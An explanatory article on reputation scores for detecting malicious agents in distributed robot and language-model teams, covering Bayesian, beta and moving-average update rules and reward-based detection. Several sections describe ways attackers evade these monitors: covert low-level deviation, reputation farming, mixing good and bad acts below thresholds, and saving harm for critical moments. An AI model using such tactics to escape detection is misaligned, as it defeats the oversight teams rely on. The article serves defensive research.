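# Reputation scores for identifying malicious agents in distributed teams

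## The setting, the scores and the assumptions they rest on

A reputation score is a number that one member of a group keeps for another, summarising that member's past behaviour to guide how far to rely on it. The idea came from online markets, where buyers rated sellers they would never meet, and from peer-to-peer file-sharing networks, where each computer had to choose which unknown computers to download from. EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm, turned download records into scores. Researchers have since applied the idea to teams of robots and software agents, recently including language models. Many of these teams have no central supervisor, so the members have to work out for themselves whether one of them is doing harm.

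Five robots searching a collapsed warehouse are an example of a distributed team. Each robot is an agent, meaning that it receives information about its surroundings and chooses what to do. Its observation is what its sensors deliver at a given moment, and its policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into its next action. Every minute the team receives a reward, a number that measures how the task is going. In this example, the reward is one point for each square metre of floor searched for the first time. It is a shared reward, meaning that all five robots get the same number, so it doesn't show how much each robot contributed.

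Now an attacker takes over robot 5 and steers it over ground that its peers have already covered. (A peer is another member of the team, as seen by the agent scoring it.) If each robot normally clears about ten square metres a minute, the team's reward drops from around 50 to around 40. A buyer who receives an empty parcel knows which seller sent it, but robot 1 sees only the team's reward and cannot tell from it whether robot 5 is circling, robot 3 is stuck or all five have reached a difficult room.

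### The team as a decision process

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step the world is in some state, which no robot sees whole. All the robots act at once, each on the strength of what it has observed itself. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the actions just taken (this is the "Markov" part). Each robot receives a new observation of its own, and the team receives one reward. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds the model from these parts:

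- $\mathbb{I}$ is the set of $n$ agents;
- $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of states, with a distribution $b_0$ over starting states;
- $\mathbb{A}_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, and one action from each agent makes up the joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
- $T(s,\mathbf{a},s') = \Pr(s' \mid \mathbf{a}, s)$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single real number;
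- $\mathbb{O}_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each joint observation after an action and its resulting state;
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma \in [0,1]$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

Note that $R$ carries no index $i$.

Agent $i$ follows a local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, the probability of choosing action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of its own actions and observations. The team seeks a set of local policies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right]$. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) adds an adversary that sees the observations of one victim $v$ and replaces the victim's actions with actions from a different policy, $\pi^{adv}$.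 The rest of the process is unchanged.

Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for all but very small problems. By Amato's count, a robot with two actions, two possible observations and four steps to act has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies, so a team of five has about $4 \times 10^{22}$ combinations. Teams therefore learn approximate policies by trial and error (reinforcement learning), commonly as neural networks. They often train together with full information and then act separately. As a result, nobody can look up what an honest robot 5 would do in a given corridor. To score a peer's reputation, the observing agent needs a baseline, a model of what an honest peer would do or what reward would follow, and it usually has to learn that too.

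### What goes in and what comes out

A reputation scheme uses rewards, the observed actions of peers, reports from other agents, or a mix of these. Rewards are the most natural evidence but the hardest to use. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that once individual rewards are added into a team reward, they cannot be recovered from the total. For example, contributions of (10, 10, 10, 10, 0) and (8, 8, 8, 8, 8) both sum to 40. This problem exists even without an attacker. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes agents that grow complacent because they cannot determine their own contribution, and notes that partial views of the world make the problem worse. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) observes that under a team-wide reward the "bad" agent still receives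 praise, just as Robot 5 receives the same 40 points as the others after contributing nothing.

Scoring individual agents on a team's joint result requires attribution, which means working out which peer caused a poor result. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes one approach for teams of language models. It gives the team a positive or negative reward for its joint answer and divides that reward among the members in proportion to their estimated contributions. It then adjusts each member's credibility score by that member's share. The accuracy of the scores is therefore limited by the accuracy of the contribution estimates.

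Such estimates are far from reliable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of three language-model systems and had experts mark the component responsible for each failure. An automated method that could read the complete record of a run, and knew the right answer to the task, identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases. When the method could read only what the agents had written, and not the inputs they had received, the figure was 54%. A team-mate's access is usually closer to the second case. The models compared, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are no longer the strongest, so the gap between the two figures is probably more informative than the figures themselves. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that one failed run can support several plausible attributions, to different agents,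 so there may not always be a single right answer.

A running score is useful because it can identify a faulty agent even when judgments about single failures are unreliable. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested three attribution methods that were weak on individual failures, but across a whole collection of failures, all three correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. Mistakes about single cases partly cancel out, provided they do not all point to the same innocent agent.

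A reputation system produces a score and usually something more. The simplest output is a flag. Kazari and colleagues define a detector for observer $i$ and peer $j$ as a function $M^{ij}$ that takes the history of $i$'s observations and $j$'s actions and returns 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal. The detector computes a score internally and raises the flag when the score crosses a threshold. A further step is blocking, which means no longer using what a peer sends or recommends, either temporarily or permanently.

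Some responses are milder than blocking. *DASH* (2025) describes a team of ground vehicles in which each vehicle starts with a trust value of about 0.5. A vehicle gains trust when its findings agree with the others' and pass a check, which is easier because this team has a command centre, and it loses trust when it deviates. The probability that a vehicle receives full data equals its current trust. Blocking can also harm the team or be impossible. Konorski, in *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity*, distinguishes schemes that only raise red flags from schemes that ostracise, and mentions communities that cannot fully remove a bad agent because it holds a scarce resource, as Robot 5 would if it carried the only thermal camera.

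### Missed attackers and false alarms

A scheme can miss an attacker or raise a false alarm by flagging an honest agent as malicious. Kazari and colleagues count both errors by episode, which is one complete run of the task. The true positive rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the detector raises an alarm, and one minus this rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of clean episodes in which it raises an alarm. Moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other.

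To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked episode as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It depends on the attack as well as the detector. In Pistonball, a simulated task for ten agents, Kazari and colleagues' detector reached 0.999 against an attacker trained to minimise the team's reward, but 0.581 against one that only nudged the victim's normal actions.

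AUC also doesn't account for how rare attackers are. Suppose one mission in a hundred has a compromised robot. A detector that never flags anyone is then right 99% of the time. For this reason, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo avoid raw accuracy in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) wherever most of their samples are benign. A better detector might catch 95% of attacks and raise false alarms in 5% of clean missions. Over a thousand missions, it would produce about ten correct alarms and fifty false ones.

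False alarms also accumulate over repeated rounds. Musaffar and colleagues had language models monitor an AI teammate that was helpful for ten rounds of a trivia game and adversarial for the next fifteen. A small model, further trained on 50 examples, flagged every adversarial round but had a false positive rate of 0.178 per round. At that rate, if the errors were independent, a helpful teammate would have about an 86% chance of at least one false flag within ten rounds. The researchers therefore required several suspicious rounds before calling the teammate malicious, and accuracy peaked at about 78% when they required three.

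Adding observers also raises the false-alarm rate. If any one of four peers can flag robot 5 as malicious, and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the team's rate is close to 8%, again assuming independence. Kazari and colleagues mention that a team could instead wait until at least $u > 1$ observers agree, though their own tests use $u = 1$.

### Malicious, faulty and weak agents

An honest agent follows the behaviour that the team agreed on or learned in training. A weak agent is honest but performs this behaviour badly, like a robot that searches at half speed because its camera is old. A faulty agent departs from the behaviour because something has broken, and nobody intends the harm. A malicious agent acts to lower the team's results, either by its own design or because an attacker has taken it over.

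The literature does not use "malicious" and "faulty" consistently. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) uses "faulty" for an agent that would count as malicious here. In its experiment, the faulty agent was told to stall the scheduling of a meeting by replying promptly and making excuses, and one such agent was enough to disrupt the process. With one language model, the professor's agent often booked the meeting with those who were available and then cancelled it after the faulty agent raised a conflict. With another, it often left the meeting unbooked. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) suggests latency, error rates and safety violations as inputs to a reputation score. An agent that stalls by replying promptly with excuses would score fairly well on latency.

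Many schemes do not try to distinguish malicious agents from faulty or weak ones. Lou et al. (2025), in *DRF*, define reputation as a mixture of trustworthiness and capability, so an underperforming agent and a hijacked one can get the same low score. Kazari and colleagues, in an earlier paper, *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that peers can perceive a victim's misbehaviour only through its actions, whether the attacker tampered with its sensors or seized its controls. Treating these cases alike is probably good enough for deciding whether to rely on a robot in the next minute. It is not good enough for deciding what to do afterwards, because a faulty robot needs repair and a weak one needs an easier job. A malicious robot, unlike one with a worn-out wheel bearing, may also change its behaviour in response to the test.

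### Six assumptions

Reputation schemes rest on some or all of the following.

1. Honest and malicious behaviour differ in something that a peer can observe. A covert attacker, which limits its deviations so that its peers' tests do not flag it, works directly against this assumption.
2. Observers can attribute results to a particular peer. Schemes that watch actions avoid most of the problem, but Kazari and colleagues still need every agent to have at least one peer that can observe or infer its actions.
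3. The baseline is accurate. Where it is wrong, honest agents lose reputation for the observer's mistake.
4. The baseline stays accurate over time. In their earlier paper, Kazari and colleagues train their predictors only after the team has finished learning, so that they can treat the policies as fixed.
5. Identities persist, so that an agent with a bad record cannot return under a new name with a clean one. Konorski lets agents change pseudonyms, but relies on a central body that can match every pseudonym to a permanent identity.
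6. Enough honest agents are connected to one another. Without them, a scheme that pools reports will pool the attackers' reports as well.

The importance of each assumption depends on the evidence a scheme uses. Schemes based on a shared reward depend most on attribution, while those based on observed actions depend on the baseline. Schemes that use reports from others also need the last two assumptions, and for them an honest majority gives only limited protection. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that several agents maintain, argues that honest agents will tend to earn higher scores when they are the majority, because their votes match the final decisions more often. It also concedes that a malicious minority with a large enough head start in reputation could prevent this. In Konorski's model, if dishonest agents are a minority and do not collude, honest agents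 can follow a policy that keeps them from ending up with higher trust than honest agents. But if dishonest agents can recognise and favour one another, they always have a strategy that gives them higher trust, however few they are.

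## How a reputation score is updated

Once robot 1 can label each round with a peer as good or bad, using either the team's rewards or the peer's actions, an update rule turns those labels into a score. The main rules are short formulas that differ mostly in how long an old outcome affects the score and how much a bad outcome lowers it.

### The odds that a peer is malicious

The most direct approach is to calculate the probability that the peer is malicious, using Bayes' rule. Robot 1 needs a prior, which is the probability it gives to malice before seeing any outcomes. It also needs to know how often bad outcomes come from malicious peers and how often from honest ones. The calculation is easiest in odds. Writing $M$ for malicious, $H$ for honest and $o_t$ for the outcome of round $t$,

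$$\frac{P(M \mid o_1,\dots,o_n)}{P(H \mid o_1,\dots,o_n)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \times \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(o_t \mid M)}{P(o_t \mid H)}.$$

A 5% prior probability that a peer is malicious corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. If bad outcomes happen 40% of the time with a malicious peer and 10% of the time with an honest one, each bad outcome multiplies the odds by 40/10 = 4, and each good outcome multiplies them by 60/90 = 2/3. If robot 5 produces three bad outcomes in five rounds, the odds become $\tfrac{1}{19} \times 4^3 \times (\tfrac{2}{3})^2 \approx 1.5$, a probability of about 60%. With a prior of 50%, the same record would give 97%, so the result depends heavily on how rare attackers are.

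This answer is correct if the two rates are right, the rounds are independent, and each peer is either always malicious or always honest. An attacker can break all three conditions. In the example, one bad outcome cancels out about 3.4 good ones, so the odds that a peer is malicious fall over time if fewer than about 23% of its outcomes are bad. A malicious robot that does harm in 20% of rounds, twice the honest rate, would eventually be rated almost certainly honest. The same update would eventually rate an honest robot as almost certainly malicious if it worked in a difficult wing and had 25% bad outcomes.

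Credit for good behaviour also builds up without limit. After fifty good outcomes, robot 5 could cause sixteen bad ones in a row before robot 1 rated it more likely to be malicious than not.

### The beta score and ageing

The beta score does without a model of the attacker. It estimates only how often a peer's outcomes are good. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, introduced it for electronic commerce, and it is probably the most widely copied rule in the field. It assumes that the peer has some fixed but unknown probability $\theta$ of producing a good outcome. At the start every value of $\theta$ is equally likely. After $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes, the observer's beliefs about $\theta$ follow a beta distribution, with density proportional to $\theta^r(1-\theta)^s$, and the score is its mean:

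$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

A new peer starts at 0.5, and robot 5, with two good outcomes and three bad ones, has a score of 3/7, or about 0.43. A robot that is weak but not malicious would get the same score from the same record, so the score isn't a probability of malice.

The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, since one good outcome in two rounds and a hundred in two hundred both give 0.5. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures uncertainty separately. In its system, computers train a shared model without a central server, and each computer keeps two counts for every peer, $\alpha$ for good outcomes and $\beta$ for bad ones, both starting at 1. The score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and the uncertainty is $1/(\alpha+\beta)$. Peers with an uncertainty above 0.1, roughly those with fewer than ten interactions, cannot take part in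 sensitive operations, whatever their score.

The fixed $\theta$ is a bigger problem. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the beta model static because it represents a peer's behaviour by one probability distribution that never changes. Robots change, and not only when an attacker takes them over. *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), which deals with road traffic, gives the example of an agent that behaved well long ago but whose sensors have since degraded, and argues that trust in such an agent should fade into uncertainty.

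The usual remedy is ageing. Before adding each new outcome, the observer multiplies both counts by a factor $\lambda$ slightly below 1:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + o, \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + (1-o),$$

where $o$ is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. An outcome from $n$ rounds ago then has weight $\lambda^n$, and all the weights together can never exceed $1/(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the value that Jia and colleagues use, a peer's whole history counts for at most twenty rounds.

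Ageing also keeps the original beta score away from 0 and 1. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies the rule to negotiating language models, where trust always stays between 1/12 and 11/12 because ageing limits the remembered evidence to at most ten units.

How quickly do such scores separate good peers from bad ones? If honest peers have good outcomes at rate $p_h$ and malicious ones at rate $p_b$, Jia and colleagues show that the expected gap between their scores after $T$ rounds is

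$$(p_h - p_b)\cdot\frac{S_T}{2\lambda^T + S_T}, \qquad S_T = \frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$ this reaches 87% of its final size after ten rounds. In their deployment, where a fifth of the nodes were unreliable and failed 40% of the time, separation took about fifty rounds. It probably took longer partly because individual scores scatter widely around the expected ones, and because each round used only 100 of the 200 training nodes.

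The final scores don't quite fit the formula either. Honest nodes ended above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40, although a node that fails 40% of the time should settle near 0.6. The result also assumes that attackers' success rates never change, and Jia and colleagues describe it as a guide to intuition rather than a full proof.

### Moving averages and the length of memory

The exponential moving average is simpler still. It keeps one number $m$ per peer and moves it a fraction $w$ of the way towards each new outcome:

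$$m \leftarrow (1-w)\,m + w\,o.$$

The moving average is closely related to the beta score with ageing. Once the counts in Jia and colleagues' version of the beta score have reached their ceiling of $1/(1-\lambda)$, each update is exactly a moving-average update with $w = 1-\lambda$. Before that, the beta score moves faster because each new outcome has little earlier evidence to outweigh. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a newcomer's first good outcome raises the beta score from 0.5 to 0.67, but raises a moving average with $w = 0.05$ only to 0.525.

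*Information-Sharing over Adaptive Networks with Self-interested Agents* (Yu, van der Schaar and Sayed, 2014) uses a moving average for agents that all estimate the same quantity and can share their estimates, though sharing takes resources. It contrasts this with eBay's score, which adds up all past feedback, and Amazon's, which averages it. Both give so much weight to an agent's old record that the agent can cheat over time.

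Yu and colleagues also found that a score can fall too far. If a neighbour refuses to share for long enough, its score decays towards zero, the observing agent stops sharing with it, and neither has a reason to start again. They therefore set a small positive minimum for the score. This makes sense for selfish agents, but it also guarantees malicious agents a way to regain cooperation.

The weight $w$ determines how long past outcomes affect the score. Suppose an attacker takes over a peer, which lowers its mean outcome from 0.9 to 0.3, and robot 1 stops relying on peers with a score below 0.6. After $n$ rounds the expected score is $0.3 + 0.6(1-w)^n$, which falls below 0.6 once $(1-w)^n < \tfrac12$. This takes 7 rounds with $w = 0.1$ and 35 with $w = 0.02$.

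A score that reacts faster is also noisier. If single outcomes are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the score keeps fluctuating with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{w/(2-w)}$. The table shows both effects. Its last two columns are for an honest peer that succeeds 90% of the time and starts with a score of 0.9.

| Weight $w$ | Rounds to react to the takeover | Standard deviation of the honest peer's score | Bad outcomes in a row that push the honest peer below 0.6 |
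|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.069 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.048 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 0.030 | 21 |

A peer that succeeds 90% of the time will rarely fail four times in a row if its failures are independent. But failures are often correlated. For example, a robot that meets one blocked corridor is likely to meet another, and a weight of 0.1 then seems much less safe. The right weight depends on how much damage an attacker can do in a round compared with the harm from losing an honest robot, and the formula doesn't include that comparison.

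### Counting bad outcomes more heavily

Many designers want trust to be slow to gain and quick to lose, so they let each bad outcome count $k$ times. The long-run effect is easy to work out. If a peer has good outcomes in a share $q$ of $n$ rounds, then its good count is about $qn$ and its bad count about $k(1-q)n$. The starting counts stop mattering as $n$ grows, and the score tends to

$$\frac{q}{q + k(1-q)}.$$

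*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) derives the same limit for its reputation-weighted reporting scheme among language-model agents, and expresses it in terms of the share of false reports.

With $k = 1$, the score is $q$. When $k$ is larger, a peer's good share $q$ must be at least $k\tau/(1-\tau+k\tau)$ for its score to stay above a threshold $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.7, raising $k$ from 1 to 3 raises the required share from 0.70 to 0.875. An honest robot that succeeds 85% of the time is well above the threshold with $k = 1$, but with $k = 3$ its score tends to 0.65 and its peers expel it.

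So in the long run, a heavier penalty has the same effect as a higher threshold, but it also makes a peer that turns bad lose its score sooner. The long-run effect is easy to overlook when choosing $k$, because a penalty of 3 sounds modest even though it requires a success rate of 87.5%.

Ageing good and bad counts at different rates has the same effect. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which covers networks of computers that control physical equipment, uses a beta score in which good behaviour fades faster than bad. If good counts age by $\rho_1$ and bad counts by a larger $\rho_2$, they settle at around $q/(1-\rho_1)$ and $(1-q)/(1-\rho_2)$. Ignoring the starting counts, the score is then given by the formula above with $k = (1-\rho_1)/(1-\rho_2)$. For example, factors of 0.85 and 0.95 amount to a threefold penalty.

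### Building a score and spending it

All these rules reward an attacker for behaving well at first. Suppose robot 5 does perfect work for 100 rounds and then starts attacking the team, with the threshold at 0.6. Under the beta score without ageing, it can cause 66 bad outcomes before its score drops below the threshold, compared with nine when $\lambda = 0.95$. Ageing therefore limits how long an attacker can rely on past good behaviour, but it also lets the attacker recover its score. About 27 good rounds bring robot 5 from 0.6 back to 0.9, and it can then attack again.

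Jia and colleagues call this reputation farming. They expect it to delay detection in their system, regard ageing as a partial defence, and leave the formal analysis to future work. They also point out that a node might take part only in tasks likely to raise its score. Hazard and Singh (2009) had earlier compared well-known reputation systems by how each responds to a strategic agent that maximises its own utility.

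An update rule could give each further bad outcome more weight than the last. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* starts each agent with a good count of 2 and a bad count of 1, a score of 2/3, so a single false report at normal weight lowers a newcomer's score to 1/2. An agent needs a score of at least 2/3 for its report alone to trigger a check. To stay at that level at normal weight, it must make two valid reports for every false one, or 20 for ten false ones. If the second false report counted twice, the third three times and so on, ten false reports would weigh as much as 55, and the agent would need 110 valid ones. The number of valid reports needed would grow roughly with the square of the number of false reports instead of in proportion to it.

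That makes long campaigns hard to sustain. But an honest agent that errs in a steady 2% of its reports would also eventually end up with a low score, unless its old errors expire.

A patient attacker can avoid the cycle by mixing good acts with bad ones. At a threshold of 0.7 and with equal weights, a peer can cause bad outcomes in nearly 30% of rounds indefinitely. With $k = 3$ the limit is 12.5%. The same limit applies to honest members' errors, so a designer who lowers it to restrict attackers also tolerates fewer honest mistakes. If the observer records only whether each outcome was good or bad, no choice of $w$, $\lambda$ or $k$ can separate an attacker that does harm in 10% of rounds from an honest peer that fails in 10% of them.

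The attacker also has the advantage of choosing which 10% of its outcomes are bad, while an honest robot's failures fall more or less anywhere. Robot 5 can search empty corridors properly and save its bad outcomes for the room with a survivor in it.

### Scoring peers by the effect of their actions

If bad outcomes differ in how much harm they do, then the score should take the harm into account. Rens, Nayak and Meyer (2018), in *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network*, proposed a framework called RepNet that does so. An impact function gives each action a number $i$ between −1 and 1 for its effect on a particular agent, given the states the agents are in. Scores also run from −1 (full distrust) to 1 (full trust), with 0 as neutral. Rens and colleagues offer two update rules. Their "difference" update, with current score $v$ and learning rate $\alpha$, is

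$$v \leftarrow \begin{cases} v + \alpha(1-v)\,i & \text{if } i \ge 0,\\ v + \alpha(1+v)\,i & \text{if } i < 0.\end{cases}$$

Rearranged, this is a moving average that steps towards 1 after a helpful act and towards −1 after a harmful one. Its weight is $\alpha|i|$, so it now depends on the size of the effect. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and robot 5 has a score of 0.8, wasting a minute in a corridor that others have searched ($i = -0.1$) lowers its score only to 0.71, while declaring an occupied room empty ($i = -1$) lowers it to −0.1 in a single update.

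The alternative, the "saturation" update, adds $\alpha i$ to the score and stops at 1 or −1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, fifty fully helpful steps bring a peer to 1 and two fully harmful ones bring it back to 0, the same result as four helpful steps followed by two harmful ones. Rens and colleagues admit that this may seem counter-intuitive, as the peer with fifty good steps appears to have earned more. For a team worried about attackers, it is arguably an advantage, since a peer can't build up credit beyond 1 to offset later harm.

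They also say that the difference update makes scores less sensitive to an occasional out-of-character act. But at the same learning rate, their formulas make a trusted peer's score more sensitive under the difference update than under saturation. Two fully harmful acts lower a score of 1 to −0.5 under the difference update and to 0 under saturation.

RepNet separates an agent's image of another (its own opinion) from the other's reputation, which combines the images held across the group. Observer $g$ estimates what each agent $i$ thinks of $h$, multiplies this by what $g$ thinks of $i$, and averages the products. If $g$ distrusts $i$ and $i$ treats $h$ badly, the reputation of $h$ therefore goes up. The framework has no messages, so $g$ forms all these opinions and estimates by watching how agents treat each other. The rule relies on distrusted agents misleading consistently, and a distrusted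 attacker that understood it could lower an honest peer's reputation by treating that peer well.

The 2018 proposal had no implementation, and Rens and colleagues called its planning algorithm highly intractable. Maoujoud and Rens (2020), in *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents*, corrected its mathematics and built a version for environments that every agent can see completely. In this version $g$ predicts the expected impact between two agents $h$ and $i$ from how likely it thinks each of their actions is:

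$$\sum_{a}\big[\delta\, P_g(a \mid i,s)\, I(h,i,s,a) + (1-\delta)\, P_g(a \mid h,s)\, I(i,h,s,a)\big].$$

Here $I(h,i,s,a)$ is the impact on $h$ when $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\delta$ sets the weight of the treatment $h$ receives relative to the treatment $h$ gives. The difference update uses the result.

The observer learns the action probabilities by Bayes' rule, and Maoujoud and Rens encountered an extreme form of the problem with fixed likelihoods. Suppose agent A offers agent B a trade and B refuses. In a deterministic world, a refusal cannot follow from the action "accept", so the estimated probability that B accepts drops to zero. No later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule only multiplies it. Maoujoud and Rens solve this by adding a small constant, 0.1 in their experiments, to every term before normalising. If accepting and refusing were the only two actions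 and began as equally likely, one refusal would then lower the probability of acceptance from 0.5 to about 0.14. The constant serves much the same purpose as Yu and colleagues' floor.

In a test with two agents, agent B refused all of agent A's offers for 20 steps, accepted them for 60 and refused them again for 20. A cut back its offers, slowly resumed them, and cut back again. It adapted faster when its planning also accounted for its own reputation with B.

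A test with three agents revealed a more serious fault. For the last third of the run, A only watched while B refused C's offers and C accepted B's. A correctly lowered B's reputation and raised C's, but it still preferred to trade with B, which had accepted A's offers earlier in the run. A's planning did not use the reputation of the agent it was about to deal with. Maoujoud and Rens suggest adding that reputation to the model of how a trade turns out. Without this change, robot 1 could see robot 5 sabotage robot 2, lower robot 5's reputation, and still rely on it.

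The designer also has to write the impact function beforehand. In the warehouse, that would mean knowing which rooms matter before anyone has searched them.

### Learned update rules

Agents can learn how to score one another instead of relying on a hand-chosen $w$, $k$ or impact function. Researchers have built learned scoring rules to promote cooperation among self-interested agents, not to find attackers. They usually test these rules in social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects.

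In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing against its four neighbours. In their method, LR2, every agent trains one neural network to decide whether to cooperate and another to rate its neighbours. An agent's reputation $P$, between 0 and 1, is a moving average of the ratings it receives. This is a familiar update rule, and the agents learn only the ratings that go into it. Each agent then learns from the reward $\beta r + (1-\beta)Pr$, where $r$ is its game reward and $\beta$ is a fixed weight, so a defector with a poor reputation keeps less of its winnings.

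Under LR2, cooperation reached 98% in a prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.3 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.3 for being exploited. Cooperation was 0% without reputation, and also 0% when agents could see reputations but these did not affect rewards. The learned ratings had an asymmetry that nobody had programmed and that resembled a penalty factor above 1. Defectors' reputations stayed below 0.1, while cooperators' reputations reached only about 0.75 when the temptation to defect was higher.

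In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise the way LR2 changes rewards, because multiplying by reputation also magnifies losses. An agent that cooperates when its partner doesn't gets a negative reward, and a better reputation makes that reward more negative. With $\beta = 0.5$, a loss of 0.1 counts in full for an agent with a reputation of 1 but only as 0.05 for an agent with a reputation of 0. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that this need not prevent cooperation, though Song and colleagues report that LR2 struggled when they made cooperating reduce an agent's own reward by more.

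Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, does not alter agents' rewards. One module adjusts an agent's scores using its neighbours' scores, and another adjusts the score of the agent's latest partner using their last two encounters. A policy then uses the adjusted scores to choose an action. All three learn together from the game's rewards, with an additional training term that pulls an agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. In groups of ten agents, cooperation fell when the researchers removed the module for neighbours' scores, and never emerged when they removed the one for direct experience.

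Learned scores are hard to interpret. Song and colleagues note that one COOPER agent may treat 0.7 as a good reputation and another may not. A fixed threshold for blocking agents would therefore mean little. When every agent could hear every other, the agents tended to alternate between cooperating with a partner and defecting against it, a rule that a human designer would be unlikely to write.

Selfish and malicious agents also have different incentives. A selfish agent stops defecting when defection no longer raises its reward, whereas a malicious agent wants the team to do badly and may not care about its own reward. Still, one of Song and colleagues' experiments shows how naturally an agent comes to mix good and bad acts. They placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules, two of which cooperated with everyone regardless of reputation. The COOPER agent cooperated reliably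 with the seven that watched its reputation and slightly less with the other two, exploiting them as much as it could without letting its reputation fall too far.

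## Evidence from rewards

The update rules require each round to be labelled good or bad. To get that label from a reward, an agent has to know what reward honest peers would have produced. It uses the difference between that reward and the actual one as evidence.

### Predicting the honest reward

Suppose robots 1 and 5 work as a pair and share a reward. Robot 1 fits a baseline to data from rounds in which it had good reason to trust robot 5, such as supervised practice missions. The baseline predicts the mean reward and its usual spread for a given situation, which includes robot 1's own action and details such as the type of room. On later missions, robot 1 subtracts the actual reward from the predicted mean. If the predicted mean is 10 in an open hall and 6 in a cluttered office, a reward of 6 is a shortfall of 4 in the hall but no shortfall in the office.

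Agents trained by reinforcement learning often have something close to a baseline already. Many of them learn a value function $V(o)$, an estimate of the total future reward after observation $o$. The temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(o') - V(o),$$

compares the reward $r$ plus the value of the new situation $o'$ with the value the agent expected beforehand. If $V$ is accurate for an honest team, $\delta$ averages zero while everyone stays honest. A persistently negative average means that results are worse than they should be, including cases where a peer leaves the team badly placed for later rounds.

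Robot 1 can use Bayes' rule to turn shortfalls in reward into odds that robot 5 is malicious. Suppose that honest rewards are independent and normally distributed, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and that a malicious robot 5 would lower the mean to 9. Each reward $r$ then multiplies the odds of malice by $e^{9.5-r}$, so a reward of 9 multiplies them by 1.65 and a reward of 10 by 0.61. After $n$ rounds with average reward $\bar r$, the total factor is $e^{n(9.5-\bar r)}$. This factor depends only on the number of rounds and the average reward, which is a good reason to test the average.

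### Single rewards and running averages

A cruder test checks each reward separately and accepts any within the expected reward range of 7 to 13, which is three standard deviations either side of the honest mean. With an honest peer, the reward falls outside this range in 0.27% of rounds. With a peer that lowers the mean to 9, it falls outside in about 2.3%. Robot 1 needs about 100 rounds with that peer to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one reward outside the range. Over 100 rounds with an honest peer, the chance of seeing one is 24%.

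In an average, the noise partly cancels and the shortfall doesn't. The average of $n$ independent rewards has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one reward. Robot 1 sets its alarm threshold $z_1$ of these units below the honest mean, with $z_1$ chosen to give the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. To detect a shortfall $d$ reliably, the attacked mean has to lie a further $z_2$ units below the threshold. So $d = (z_1+z_2)\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and

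$$n = \left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

For 1% false alarms $z_1$ is 2.33, and for 90% detection $z_2$ is 1.28. The table applies the formula with $\sigma = 1$.

| Shortfall in mean reward | Rounds with a reward outside 7 to 13 | Rounds the average needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.27% | – |
| 2 | 15.9% | 4 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.64% | 53 |
| 0.2 | 0.32% | 326 |
| 0.1 | 0.28% | 1,302 |

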